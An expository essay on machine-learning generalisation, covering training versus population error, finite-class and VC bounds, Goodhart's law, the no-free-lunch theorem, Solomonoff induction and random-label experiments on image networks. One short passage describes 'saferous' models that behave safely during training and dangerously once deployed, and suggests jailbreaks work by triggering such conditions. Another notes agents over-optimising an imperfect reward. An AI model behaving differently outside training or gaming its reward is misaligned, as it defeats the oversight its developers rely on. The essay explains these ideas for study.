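# When a perfect score on the sample says nothing about the error: the gap between fitting data and generalising

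## Training error, population error and the gap between them

In machine learning, generalisation is the ability of a learned rule to give correct answers on inputs it was not trained on. A learning algorithm takes a finite set of examples, each an input with its correct label, and returns a rule that agrees closely with them. The rule is meant for inputs whose labels are not already known. Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of how far agreement on the examples carries over to those inputs.

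A rule can match every training example and still be wrong on most of the examples that come afterwards. Whether the person who trained it can notice this depends on what other information they have.

### Twenty emails

Suppose a small office wants a spam filter. A clerk takes twenty messages at random from the office's mail and marks each one as spam or not spam. Half of all the office's mail is spam.

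A *hypothesis* is a rule that maps each input to a predicted label. One hypothesis for the office is "spam if the message contains the word *invoice*, otherwise not spam". The *hypothesis class* is the set of rules the learning algorithm can choose from, such as all rules of that form, one for each dictionary word. *Training error* is the share of training examples that a hypothesis gets wrong. If the invoice rule mislabels three of the clerk's twenty messages, its training error is 15%. *Population error* is the probability that the hypothesis is wrong on a new input from a stated distribution, in this case the mail that reaches this office. If the invoice rule mislabels 20% of that mail, its population error is 20%. The *generalisation gap* is population error minus training error, here five percentage points.

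In symbols, for a hypothesis h and n examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ):

training error = (number of examples with h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / n

population error = P[h(x) ≠ y], for a new pair (x, y) from the same distribution

Anyone who has the sample can calculate the training error by counting. The population error has to be estimated because, according to the *Generalization* chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, nobody ever sees the distribution itself or an infinite stream of examples from it.

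A filter could simply store the clerk's twenty messages with their labels, return the stored label when one of them turns up again, and pass everything else as "not spam". Its training error would be zero, but its population error would be about 50%, because it would let all new spam through. The generalisation gap would therefore also be about 50%. The textbook gives a similar example with two students. Ellie has memorised the answers to every past exam, while Irene has a poor memory but has picked up patterns that give her 90%. Ellie easily outscores Irene if the exam reuses old questions, but if the questions are new, Irene may well keep her 90% while Ellie's memorised answers don't help her.

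### No errors in a thousand

Suppose next that the office buys a finished filter and tests it on a *held-out set* of 1,000 messages, which are labelled examples from the training distribution that nobody used in training. The filter makes no mistakes on them. How large could its population error still be?

If the filter's population error is p, the chance that it makes no errors on n independent messages is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With n = 1,000, the limit is 0.3%, and a filter with a higher population error would get all 1,000 messages right less than one time in twenty.

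Medical statisticians know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications. They credited the formula to Hanley and restricted it to samples of more than 30. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, derive the rule from an exact one-sided confidence limit, but object to treating 3 as a reasonable upper limit on the number of events in a future sample. If the true rate is 3/n, the next n trials will contain three events on average, and about 35% of such samples will contain four or more.

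The calculation is almost as simple for a filter that makes some mistakes. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that measured error and population error differ by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For n = 1,000 messages and 95% confidence, the margin is about ±4.3 percentage points. Neither calculation depends on what is inside the filter, which could be a check for a single word or a network with a trillion parameters. The office is only estimating an average from independent draws, so fresh labelled examples from the right distribution are enough to estimate the error of a fixed rule.

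### The best of a thousand coin flips

In training, the algorithm sees the labels before it picks the rule, and the same twenty labels must serve both to choose the rule and to measure how good it is. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) identifies this double use as the central difficulty of the subject.

We can gauge the size of the effect with rules that are worthless by design. Each rule uses an arbitrary scrambling recipe to turn the text of a message into a number, then answers "spam" if the number is odd and "not spam" if it is even. Because the recipe has nothing to do with spam, every such rule is wrong on half of the office's mail, and its answers on the clerk's twenty messages are like twenty coin flips.

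There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences of right and wrong over twenty messages, and 1,351 of them have at least 17 right, so a single scrambling rule does that well with a probability of about 0.13%. If an algorithm tries a thousand scrambling rules and keeps the best one, there is a 72% chance that it gets at least 17 right. Its training error is then 15% or less, as good as the invoice rule's, although its population error is 50%. Among 2²⁰ scrambling rules, the expected number with a perfect score is one, and the chance that there is at least one is 63%.

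The office had also bought a filter beforehand, and it too got all twenty messages right. Solving (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit of 14% on that filter's error rate. The scrambling rule got the same perfect score on the same messages but is wrong on half of all messages. An inspector who saw only the scores could not tell the two rules apart, because they differ in how they came to be tested.

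Choosing a rule by its training error can still work. Suppose one good rule, right on 95% of the mail, is added to a thousand scramblers. It has a 92% chance of getting 18 or more of the twenty messages right, while the best scrambler does that well only 18% of the time, so the lowest training error will usually point to the good rule. Among a million scramblers it usually won't, because about 210 of them will get 18 or more right and about 20 will get 19 or more. With 1,000 labelled messages instead of twenty, the good rule stands out even among a million, since it gets around 950 right and the luckiest scrambler almost certainly gets fewer than 600. Whether training error identifies the good rule therefore depends on the number of rules relative to the number of examples.

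### What the choice costs

For a finite class and a rule with zero training error, a short argument shows how the number of examples needed depends on the number of rules in the class. Zhao gives the full proof.

Call a rule bad if its population error is greater than ε. A particular bad rule gets one random example right with a probability below 1 − ε, and gets all n right with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is never more than e^(−εn). Now let the class contain |H| rules. The chance that at least one of several things happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances (probabilists call this the union bound), so the chance that *any* bad rule in the class has a clean record is at most |H|·e^(−εn). Choose a small number δ for the risk of being misled, set |H|·e^(−εn) = δ, and solve for ε. With a probability of at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every rule in the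 class with zero training error satisfies

population error ≤ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / n

The statement covers every rule in the class at once, so it holds for whichever one the algorithm returns, however it made its choice. This is a *generalisation bound*, a proved upper limit on population error that needs no held-out data. Here it is for n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05:

| Rules in the class | Upper limit on population error |
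|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 1.7% |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 7.2% |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 70% |

If the class contains only one rule, the formula reduces to the rule of three, because ln(1/0.05) is about 3. Anything above 0.3% comes from having more than one rule to choose from. The limit grows slowly with the size of the class. Doubling the class adds only 0.07 of a percentage point, and with a million candidates the limit is still under 2%.

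But with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules the limit is 70%, which is worse than the 50% error of tossing a coin. A bound no better than the error of guessing is *vacuous*. Counting bits is one way to see why the bound fails here. Naming one rule out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ takes 1,000 bits, and the labels of 1,000 examples also take 1,000 bits, so the choice of rule can store every label, as the memorising filter does. Zhao treats the bound as a version of Occam's razor, in which a rule is unlikely to have reproduced a list of labels by luck if its description is much shorter than the list.

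The class has to be fixed before anyone sees the sample. An analyst cheats, perhaps unintentionally, by studying the clerk's messages, writing down one rule that happens to fit, and then declaring that the class has size one. The count should include every rule the analyst would have been ready to write down if the messages had been different, and outside a textbook the number of such rules can be very hard to state.

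A vacuous bound is also no evidence that the rule is bad. The 70% means only that this argument, from these facts, does not rule out a useless rule. The union bound adds up the chances that each bad rule passes, as if no two could pass together, and it doesn't account for an algorithm that tends to pick good rules.

When the best available rule still makes some training errors, the same adding-up works with Hoeffding's inequality in place of (1 − ε)ⁿ. It shows that, with high probability, training error is close to population error for every rule in the class, a property called *uniform convergence*. For 2²⁰ rules and 1,000 examples the margin is 9.4 percentage points, much looser than 1.7%, because it has to hold for rules of every quality and in both directions. On twenty messages, the training errors of the thousand scrambling rules scatter widely around the true 50%, and the lowest is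 far below it. On 1,000 messages, with 95% confidence, all thousand are within 7.3 points of it. Once a class has converged like this, the algorithm can pick the rule with the lowest training error without being misled by the score.

### Classes too large to count

Most classes used in practice have weights that can take any real value, so |H| is infinite and the formula gives no finite limit. Storing each weight in 32 bits makes |H| finite, but 23 weights are already enough to make the limit for 1,000 examples vacuous.

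That count is far too pessimistic, because most changes to a weight alter no prediction on the sample. Two rules that give every example the same label have the same training error, so we can treat them as one rule here and count labellings instead. The *VC dimension* of a class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, suppose the inputs are points on a sheet of paper and each rule is a straight line with a different label on each side. Three points in a triangle can have any of their eight labellings, but no arrangement of four points allows all sixteen, so the VC dimension is 3.

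Above that size, the number of labellings grows much more slowly. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class with VC dimension 3 can label 1,000 points in at most about 167 million ways (a little over 2²⁷), out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings. Such a class, even if infinite, therefore behaves much like a modest finite one. Uniform convergence follows, with a margin that shrinks as the sample grows relative to the VC dimension. Zhao also cites a theorem that a class of yes-or-no rules is learnable from a finite sample exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Learnable here means that one sample size suffices whatever the distribution and whichever rule in the class is the true one.

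VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters for straight lines, but not in general. The class "the sign of sin(ax)" has a single adjustable parameter, a, and infinite VC dimension, since a sine wave of high enough frequency can match any labels on suitably placed points. For simple networks whose units output only a sign, Zhao derives an upper limit on VC dimension of the order of p·log p, where p is the number of weights. This argument therefore gives no useful guarantee for a network with many more weights than training examples.

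VC dimension is a worst-case measure, so a single set of inputs can make it large even if such inputs never occur. *Rademacher complexity* instead uses the inputs in the sample. To compute it, we replace their labels with coin flips and see how well the best rule in the class can match them. The average match over many rounds of coin flips, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect fit, is the complexity of the class on those inputs. (Textbooks differ in the details. Zhao's version compares the random signs with a rule's mistakes instead of its predictions.) For a thousand scrambling rules, it is about 0.7 on twenty messages and about 0.1 on 1,000. A close fit to the real labels is evidence that a rule will generalise if the class can barely fit random labels, but not by itself if the class can fit any labels. Large image networks can fit random labels on real photographs almost perfectly.

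The expected generalisation gap can be expressed without reference to the size of the class. It exactly equals the average fall in error on a new example when that example replaces one in the training set and the model is retrained, where the average is over samples and replacements. Zhao proves this identity in a few lines. The memorising filter, for example, is wrong half the time on messages it hasn't stored and never wrong on those it has, so its gap is 50 points.

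### Goodhart's law, and how much of it applies

In the early 1970s central banks began to set policy by monetary targets. Each bank tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures that the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once the authorities use it to control something. The standard printed source is Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*. In a later account, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its popular wording in 1997: "When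 a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Training error is a proxy of this kind. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes minimising error on the sample as a common proxy for minimising the unknown error on the population. For any single rule fixed in advance, the proxy is unbiased, meaning that the rule's training error, averaged over many samples, equals its population error. But if we choose the rule with the lowest training error, that error tends to be lower than the rule's population error, because the rule ranked first partly by luck with this particular sample. This selection effect is all that the law adds when fitting a sample. Unlike in the British money market, nobody was gaming the measure, and the emails did not react to the filter.

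In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate four mechanisms that the term "Goodhart's law" has come to cover. The coin-flip example illustrates the *regressional* one. In their simplest model, proxy = goal + noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. The scrambling rules all have the same goal value, a 50% error, so their ranking is entirely noise. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls it the easiest variant to beat: "just use Bayes!" Both claims can hold because, although selection always inflates the winner's score, someone who knows how many candidates there were and how noisy the scores are can work out a correction. The ln |H| in the finite-class bound is a crude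 correction of this kind.

*Extremal* failure is a different problem, in which the relationship between proxy and goal held where somebody checked it but fails somewhere else. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for, and they note that a form of the same problem occurs in statistics and machine learning as "out of sample prediction". *Embedded Agency* relates the difference between the two variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Suppose the office's bought filter passed its 1,000 tests on English mail, and a new branch in Lisbon then starts forwarding mail in Portuguese. The limit of 0.3% still holds for the English mail but doesn't apply to the Portuguese mail, and testing another 100,000 English messages would not change that.

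The Lisbon case doesn't fully fit Manheim and Garrabrant's category. In their account, selection pushes a system into unfamiliar territory, but in Lisbon the mail changed without anyone selecting anything. This is called *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs used for training or testing and those met in use. The two cases call for different ways of finding the error. Fresh examples from the same distribution expose a rule that owes its score to selection, but they don't help with inputs the proxy never covered. Those require labelled examples of the new inputs, or an argument about how they relate to the old ones.

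Manheim and Garrabrant's other two variants require someone to act. In *causal* failure, a person changes the score without changing what it stood for, as when a teacher alters grades. In *adversarial* failure, another party with its own aims responds to the measure, as when a spammer learns of the invoice rule and stops using the word. Neither can arise from twenty labelled messages in a file, but both become possible once the system being tested, or whoever built it, can adapt to the test. Even without bad intent, a held-out set becomes less reliable if people repeatedly use it to choose between models, a risk that Hardt (2025) describes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* for the public test sets on which researchers compete.

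El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal, with long tails (frequent very large discrepancies) favouring harm. The scrambling rules are an example of the weak form, because the best of a million is no worse a filter than one picked at random, and the office is wrong only about how good it is. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports harm in practice. In experiments across a wide range of environments, training an agent on an imperfect reward beyond some critical point often made it worse at the real task.

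### Invisible to whom?

The scrambling rule scored perfectly on the clerk's twenty messages, but its population error is 50%. Whether someone can discover this depends on what information they have. A manager who sees only the filter and its score cannot tell. A colleague who also knows that the algorithm tried a million candidates knows that the score is no evidence that the filter works, but not whether this particular filter is useless. Anyone with twenty more labelled messages will find out almost at once, because the rule has about a one in a million chance of classifying them all correctly.

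Detecting the error can also take a lot of computing time. Someone who has only the twenty messages and a description of the class can label the messages by coin flip and search the class for a rule that fits those labels. If the search keeps succeeding over repeated flips, the perfect score on the real labels was no evidence of a low error. A laptop can search a million rules in moments, but nobody could ever check 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules one by one, and whether there is a shortcut depends on the class. An error that is detectable in principle may therefore be undetectable in practice. Whether it can be detected depends on who is trying to detect it, what evidence they have and how much computing time they can use.

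## Three known values of an unknown function

The finite-class bound requires a class of rules fixed in advance, but it provides no way to choose one. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) use a small example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* to show how much depends on that choice. An unknown function f takes and returns whole numbers from 0 to 18. Three of its values are known: f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The task is to find f(0).

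A function of this kind is a list of 19 values, and the three known ones leave the other 16 open. Each of those could be any of 19 numbers, so 19¹⁶ functions fit the data, about 288 quintillion. If we also require f(0) = 0, 19¹⁵ functions are left, about 15 quintillion. Requiring f(0) = 9, or any other value, leaves the same number. Counting the functions that fit therefore gives no reason to prefer 0, the answer most people would give.

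### Two classes of 361 rules

Here are two of the functions that fit:

f₁(x) = x

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

The arithmetic is modulo 19, so we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19. At 4, 8 and 11 the product in f₂ is zero, so f₂ returns its input there, just as f₁ does. At 0 the product is −352, and adding 19 × 19 = 361 gives 9. Because 19 is prime, the product is zero only when one of its factors is, so the two functions disagree at all sixteen other inputs. If f₁ is the true function and all 19 inputs are equally likely, f₂ has a training error of zero and a population error of 16/19, or 84%. If f₂ is the true function, f₁ has the 84% error. Nobody can detect either error from the three known values, but a fourth value, at any other input, would rule out at least one of the two functions.

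Class size alone gives no reason to prefer f₁ to f₂. f₁ is one of only 19² = 361 straight lines a₁x + a₀, while there are 19⁴ = 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. But f₂ multiplies out to x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, so it also belongs to a class of 361, the polynomials of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Each of these two small classes contains exactly one rule that fits the three values, and each would contain a rule that fits three randomly chosen values only one time in 19. The finite-class bound depends only on the number of rules and the number of examples, so it is the same for both classes, and with three examples it is vacuous.

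One fair objection is that we built the second class after looking at the data. There are 361 classes of this form, one for each choice of the x³ and x² coefficients. Nineteen of them contain a rule that fits, and those nineteen rules give nineteen different values at 0. Anyone who picks the class after seeing the data is in effect choosing from all 130,321 polynomials. But the objection applies only to how we found the class. If someone had written down x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ before seeing the data, the arithmetic would be the same, and Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the situation is then formally symmetric. Whichever class contains the true rule will do well, and the other will do badly.

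A preference for low-degree polynomials doesn't settle the choice either. "Round down to a multiple of ten" is a simple rule, yet no polynomial of degree three or less matches more than ten of its 19 values. Something other than the data has to make a learner prefer f₁ to f₂. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

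The same count works for any number of inputs and labels. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and we know the correct labels of m inputs. Then exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the known labels, and at any other input, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them give each possible label. This is the simplest form of the *no-free-lunch theorem*.

To prove it, we write a function as a list of n labels. The data fix m entries and leave n − m free, with k options for each, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ lists fit. If we also fix one of the free entries, n − m − 1 remain free, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ lists fit, whichever label we chose.

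A learning algorithm uses only the known labels, so it makes the same prediction at a new input whichever of the fitting functions is the true one. That prediction is right for exactly one in k of the fitting functions, whether it comes from a neural network, a straight-line fit or a program that always answers 7. The spread of results is also the same for every algorithm. In the example, any way of filling in the sixteen missing values is entirely right for one of the 19¹⁶ functions and wrong at all sixteen inputs for 42% of them.

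David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved theorems of this kind for classification in the 1990s. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) recount how Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On this reading, cross-validation (choosing the method that does best on data held back from training) is no better justified than choosing the method that does worst on that data.

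Wolpert measured performance by *off-training-set error*, the probability of a wrong label on an input that did not occur in the training sample. Population error also counts inputs the learner has already seen, so memorising those inputs lowers it. If f₁ is the truth, f₂ has a population error of 84% but an off-training-set error of 100%. Wolpert considered off-training-set error the more natural measure of generalisation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald are less convinced, because when labels are noisy the learner still has something to estimate about inputs it has seen. The choice hardly matters when there are many possible inputs. For example, with 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely, and fewer than a million training examples, the two errors differ on average by less than about one in a million.

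The theorem is compatible with the guarantees of learning theory because it averages over all functions, not because of the choice of measure. Under that average, a small class almost never contains a useful rule. In the example of the office with a thousand rules and 1,000 messages, suppose a coin flip decides whether each message is spam. Uniform convergence then keeps every rule's training error near its population error of 50%, so the office can see that none of them works. A small class makes a good training score reliable, but the class will contain a good rule only through luck or prior knowledge.

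### Held-out tests and past problems

Using held-out values to choose a function does not help a learner that has no bias predict the remaining inputs. Suppose the learner picks one of the 19¹⁶ fitting functions at random and checks it at two inputs set aside for testing, say 2 and 15. The function has a 1 in 361 chance of passing, so if the learner keeps drawing until one passes, it needs 361 draws on average. The two held-out values have then become training data. The chosen function is a random pick from the 19¹⁴ functions that fit all five values, and the learner is still guessing at the other fourteen inputs.

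This doesn't contradict the rule of three, which let the office trust a bought filter after 1,000 clean tests. That calculation limits how often a bad rule passes, but not what share of the passing rules are bad. If nearly all the candidates are bad, nearly all those that pass will be bad too.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same count applies, one level up, to the more promising idea of learning the bias from experience. The idea is that simple rules have worked on earlier problems, so we should expect them to work on the next. We can number the 19¹⁹ possible functions and list the number of the correct function for each problem in turn. This list is itself a function, whose values we know for past problems but not for the next one. Even if the correct function was f(x) = x for each of the first hundred problems, any of the 19¹⁹ functions could be correct for problem 101, and each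 appears there in equally many continuations of the list.

The same limit applies to evolution. In the paper's toy version, each creature can compute one function, and each day it survives only if it returns that day's input unchanged. Suppose the first three inputs are 4, 8 and 11. After three days, all the survivors fit those three values. If the original population covered all functions evenly, a new input on the fourth day leaves one in 19 of them alive, the same survival rate as on the first day.

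### Hume's bread and Goodman's emeralds

The philosophical problem is older than the theorem. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume asked what entitles us to expect that bread, which has nourished us until now, will nourish us tomorrow. Logic doesn't, because bread could fail to nourish us without contradiction. Hume argued that experience doesn't either, because any argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Sterkenburg and Grünwald read the no-free-lunch theorems as versions of Hume's point about logic, since it is logically possible for any learning algorithm to perform badly. The count over past problems parallels his point about experience.

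Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) adds a difficulty closer to f₁ and f₂. A thing is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

Goodman argued that whether "grue" is an artificial compound depends on which words we start from. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the date and otherwise green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, otherwise bleen", and they would find it just as artificial. Likewise, if f₂ is the basic operation, then f₁ is the contrived one, f₂(x) − (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11).

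Assuming that the future resembles the past is therefore not enough to choose a prediction, since both functions continue a past pattern. Goodman's solution was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue" because people have used it in far more predictions. This plausibly describes how people choose, but as a reason to expect the choice to succeed, it is another appeal to past problems.

Ebtekar and colleagues apply this problem to AI safety. For any condition that holds throughout a model's training but not once the model is in use, "saferous" means safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. A developer who trained the model on safe answers therefore also trained it on saferous ones. They suggest that most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training, work by introducing such a condition.

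### Real problems are not a random draw

The usual reply to the theorem is that real problems aren't drawn evenly from all functions. Under an even draw, the label of a new input is independent of every label seen so far, so assuming one amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Wolpert held that critics must show that the real distribution favours their algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald shift the burden of proof back by asking why anyone should accept the even distribution, or any objective distribution over learning problems. Their objection seems right, and it removes the support for the claim that all algorithms are equally good.

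A weaker theorem still holds without assuming any distribution over problems. For every algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. For example, a learner that fits straight lines would fail if f₂ were the true function, while a learner using the other class of 361 rules would succeed.

Knowing that real problems are unevenly distributed also doesn't tell us which bias a learner should have. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that there is a free lunch if simpler problems are more probable. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that the theorem's practical relevance depends on how well a learner's bias matches real problems, and that a preference for low complexity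 is enough for data of low complexity. This reasonably explains why learning has worked, but as a justification it relies on past success. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), who favour such a preference themselves, acknowledge in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that this kind of reasoning is circular.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose a weaker guarantee, one that is relative to a class of rules. Many standard algorithms take both the data and such a class as inputs, and the user's assumptions go into the class. If the algorithm picks the rule with the lowest training error from 361 candidates, using 300 independent examples, its expected population error is at most ten percentage points above that of the best candidate. An algorithm that picks the rule with the *highest* training error is similarly guaranteed to end up close to the worst candidate. This is a good reason to prefer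 the first algorithm when both use the same class, regardless of Wolpert's average.

This works for judging algorithms, but it doesn't choose between f₁ and f₂, because both classes come with the same guarantee. The user needs a reason to believe in the class, and that reason will rest on an earlier inference with its own assumptions. They follow the philosopher Elliott Sober in holding that each inference needs some assumption about its own subject, but that all inferences need not share a single assumption. This replaces Hume's circle with a regress, and they accept that the regress leads back to the original problem of induction. They also concede that the separation between algorithm and class is unclear in deep learning, where the class can represent almost any function and much of the bias comes from the training procedure.

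### A preference for short programs

Ebtekar and colleagues want to justify the bias itself. They start from Solomonoff induction, proposed by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, which predicts with a weighted mixture of all possible computer programs. Roughly, a program of L bits starts with weight 2⁻ᴸ and loses weight whenever it gives a low probability to what then happens. Suppose f₁ takes 20 bits on a certain computer and f₂ takes 50. Then f₁ starts with about a billion times the weight of f₂. Both predict the three known values perfectly, so the ratio doesn't change, and the preference for f₁ comes entirely from the starting weights.

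The argument for the mixture is a guarantee about its *log loss*, which is log₂(1/p) bits for a prediction that gave probability p to the actual outcome. Each program is part of the mixture, so the mixture gives any sequence of outcomes at least 2⁻ᴸ times the probability that the program gives it. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss is at most L bits more than the program's, however long the sequence is.

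But a program's length depends on the programming language. They therefore connect the computer to a store of everything the learner already has, such as its software, its files and the web, and count only what a program must add to it. They prove that a rival can do substantially better than the mixture only if its code contains information about the data that is missing from the store. No short program can create such information, even with the help of random numbers. The formula for f₂ is an example, since it contains 4, 8 and 11, the inputs that somebody happened to look up. A learner could easily settle on f₁ after the first value, but would have no practical way of singling out f₂ before seeing all three.

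The claim is only that no method available to the learner would do much better over the whole sequence. It does not guarantee that f(0) is 0.

Several objections predate this version and concern the older one, which has no store. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, describes "gruesome" computers, on which a run of zeros followed by ones has a shorter program than an endless run of zeros. The standard defence is that different computers lead to the same predictions in the long run, but this helps little after only three values. The store helps because it can hold every language the learner knows, but the new guarantee still includes a constant that depends on the underlying computer. A blind guess at f(0) incurs a loss of log₂ 19, or 4.2 bits, so if the constant is ten bits, the guarantee puts no useful limit on that one prediction. Ebtekar and colleagues would choose a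 computer that keeps the constants small. This is sensible, but the choice of computer can then introduce the preference for f₁, and Goodman's speakers of "grue" might choose a different computer.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, as its inventor knew. Hilary Putnam's argument from 1963 shows why any workable substitute will fail on some sequences. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can build a computable sequence that the program never learns to predict, by always choosing the bit to which it gives the lower probability. Neth concludes that defenders of Solomonoff induction face a dilemma, because the exact method makes the choice of computer irrelevant in the long run but nobody can use it, while two usable approximations may disagree for ever.

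Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, goes further and argues that the advice to approximate the ideal is almost empty, because any computable method counts as an approximation for some choice of computer. He also doubts that simplicity contributes anything, because the long-run guarantee needs every program to have positive weight and holds whether or not we call the weights a preference for simplicity. He recommends accepting that every usable method has a restrictive bias and thinking hard about which bias suits the problem. This seems the more useful advice for someone who has to make a decision from three values.

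Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge a further limit. Their guarantee is for log loss, whereas training error and population error count mistakes. If a predictor must commit to 0 or 1 at each step, Putnam's construction produces a sequence on which it is wrong every time, although a program that always answers 0, or one that always answers 1, would be right at least half the time. No computer could generate such a sequence for the Solomonoff mixture, and Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that one would arise naturally. They suspect that some bound exists for other kinds of loss, but leave it to future work.

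## An image network that learns random labels

We could write down the functions f₁ and f₂ and check that both fit the same three values. A trained neural network is a rule with millions of weights, and nobody can list the other rules that would have fitted its training data equally well. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues studied the same question by experiment. They trained standard image networks on correctly labelled photographs, then trained the same networks in the same way on the same photographs with random labels.

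### Fifty thousand photographs

Most of the runs used CIFAR10, a collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each is 32 pixels square and belongs to one of ten classes, such as dogs or airplanes. For the random-label runs, every training image got a label drawn at random from the ten, so a dog might count as an airplane, and it kept that label throughout training. The networks were reduced versions of Inception and AlexNet, two well-known image-recognition designs, and two plainer networks with one and three hidden layers. These are the accuracies with all optional safeguards against overfitting switched off:

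| Network | Weights | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Plain, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

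The small Inception network had a training error of zero in both runs, but its population error was about 14% with the true labels and 90% with random ones. Guessing would also give an error of 90%. Random labels lengthened training only by "a small constant factor". The network took longer to start fitting them but then finished quickly, and the experimenters did not have to adjust any settings.

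In separate experiments, they also scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, scrambled each image differently, and replaced the photographs with pure noise. The networks still fitted the training set. The networks also fitted it when only some of the labels were random, and the test error then rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. On ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, a full-sized Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy with random labels. With the true labels, it reached 99.53% training accuracy and 59.80% test accuracy.

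### What follows from a perfect fit

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random labels, so it is close to its maximum for these networks on these images, and the bound that uses it is vacuous. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network needs only 2n + d weights to fit any labels on n different inputs of d numbers each.

The proof builds the network. We use d weights to turn each input into a single number, different for every input, and sort the inputs by that number. The network has n hidden units. Each unit outputs zero up to a threshold, after which its output rises in a straight line, and we put one threshold just below each of the sorted numbers. The lowest input then activates only the first unit, so we can set that unit's output weight to give the right label. The next input activates the first two units, and we set the second weight to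 correct whatever the first one gets wrong. We continue until every label is right. For CIFAR10, with images cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, this takes 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has.

Small Inception reaches zero training error whether the labels are true or random, so we can't infer anything about its population error from zero training error.

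A perfect fit does not guarantee a good rule even with the true labels, which, unlike random ones, can be predicted. In the table, the plain network with three hidden layers also fitted all 50,000 true labels, but it was wrong on 48% of the test images, against 14% for small Inception.

A perfect fit is not a reliable sign of high error either. Small Inception fitted its training data perfectly and still reached 86% test accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with what Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, describe as the classical statistical intuition. It reached 86% without the usual safeguards. Adding random cropping of the images and *weight decay*, which keeps pulling all weights towards zero, raised its test accuracy only to 89%.

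Twenty fresh labelled photographs are enough to tell the two Inception networks apart. If the inspector accepts any network that labels at least ten of them correctly, the one trained on random labels passes less than once in 100,000 tries, and the one trained on true labels fails less than once in 40,000.

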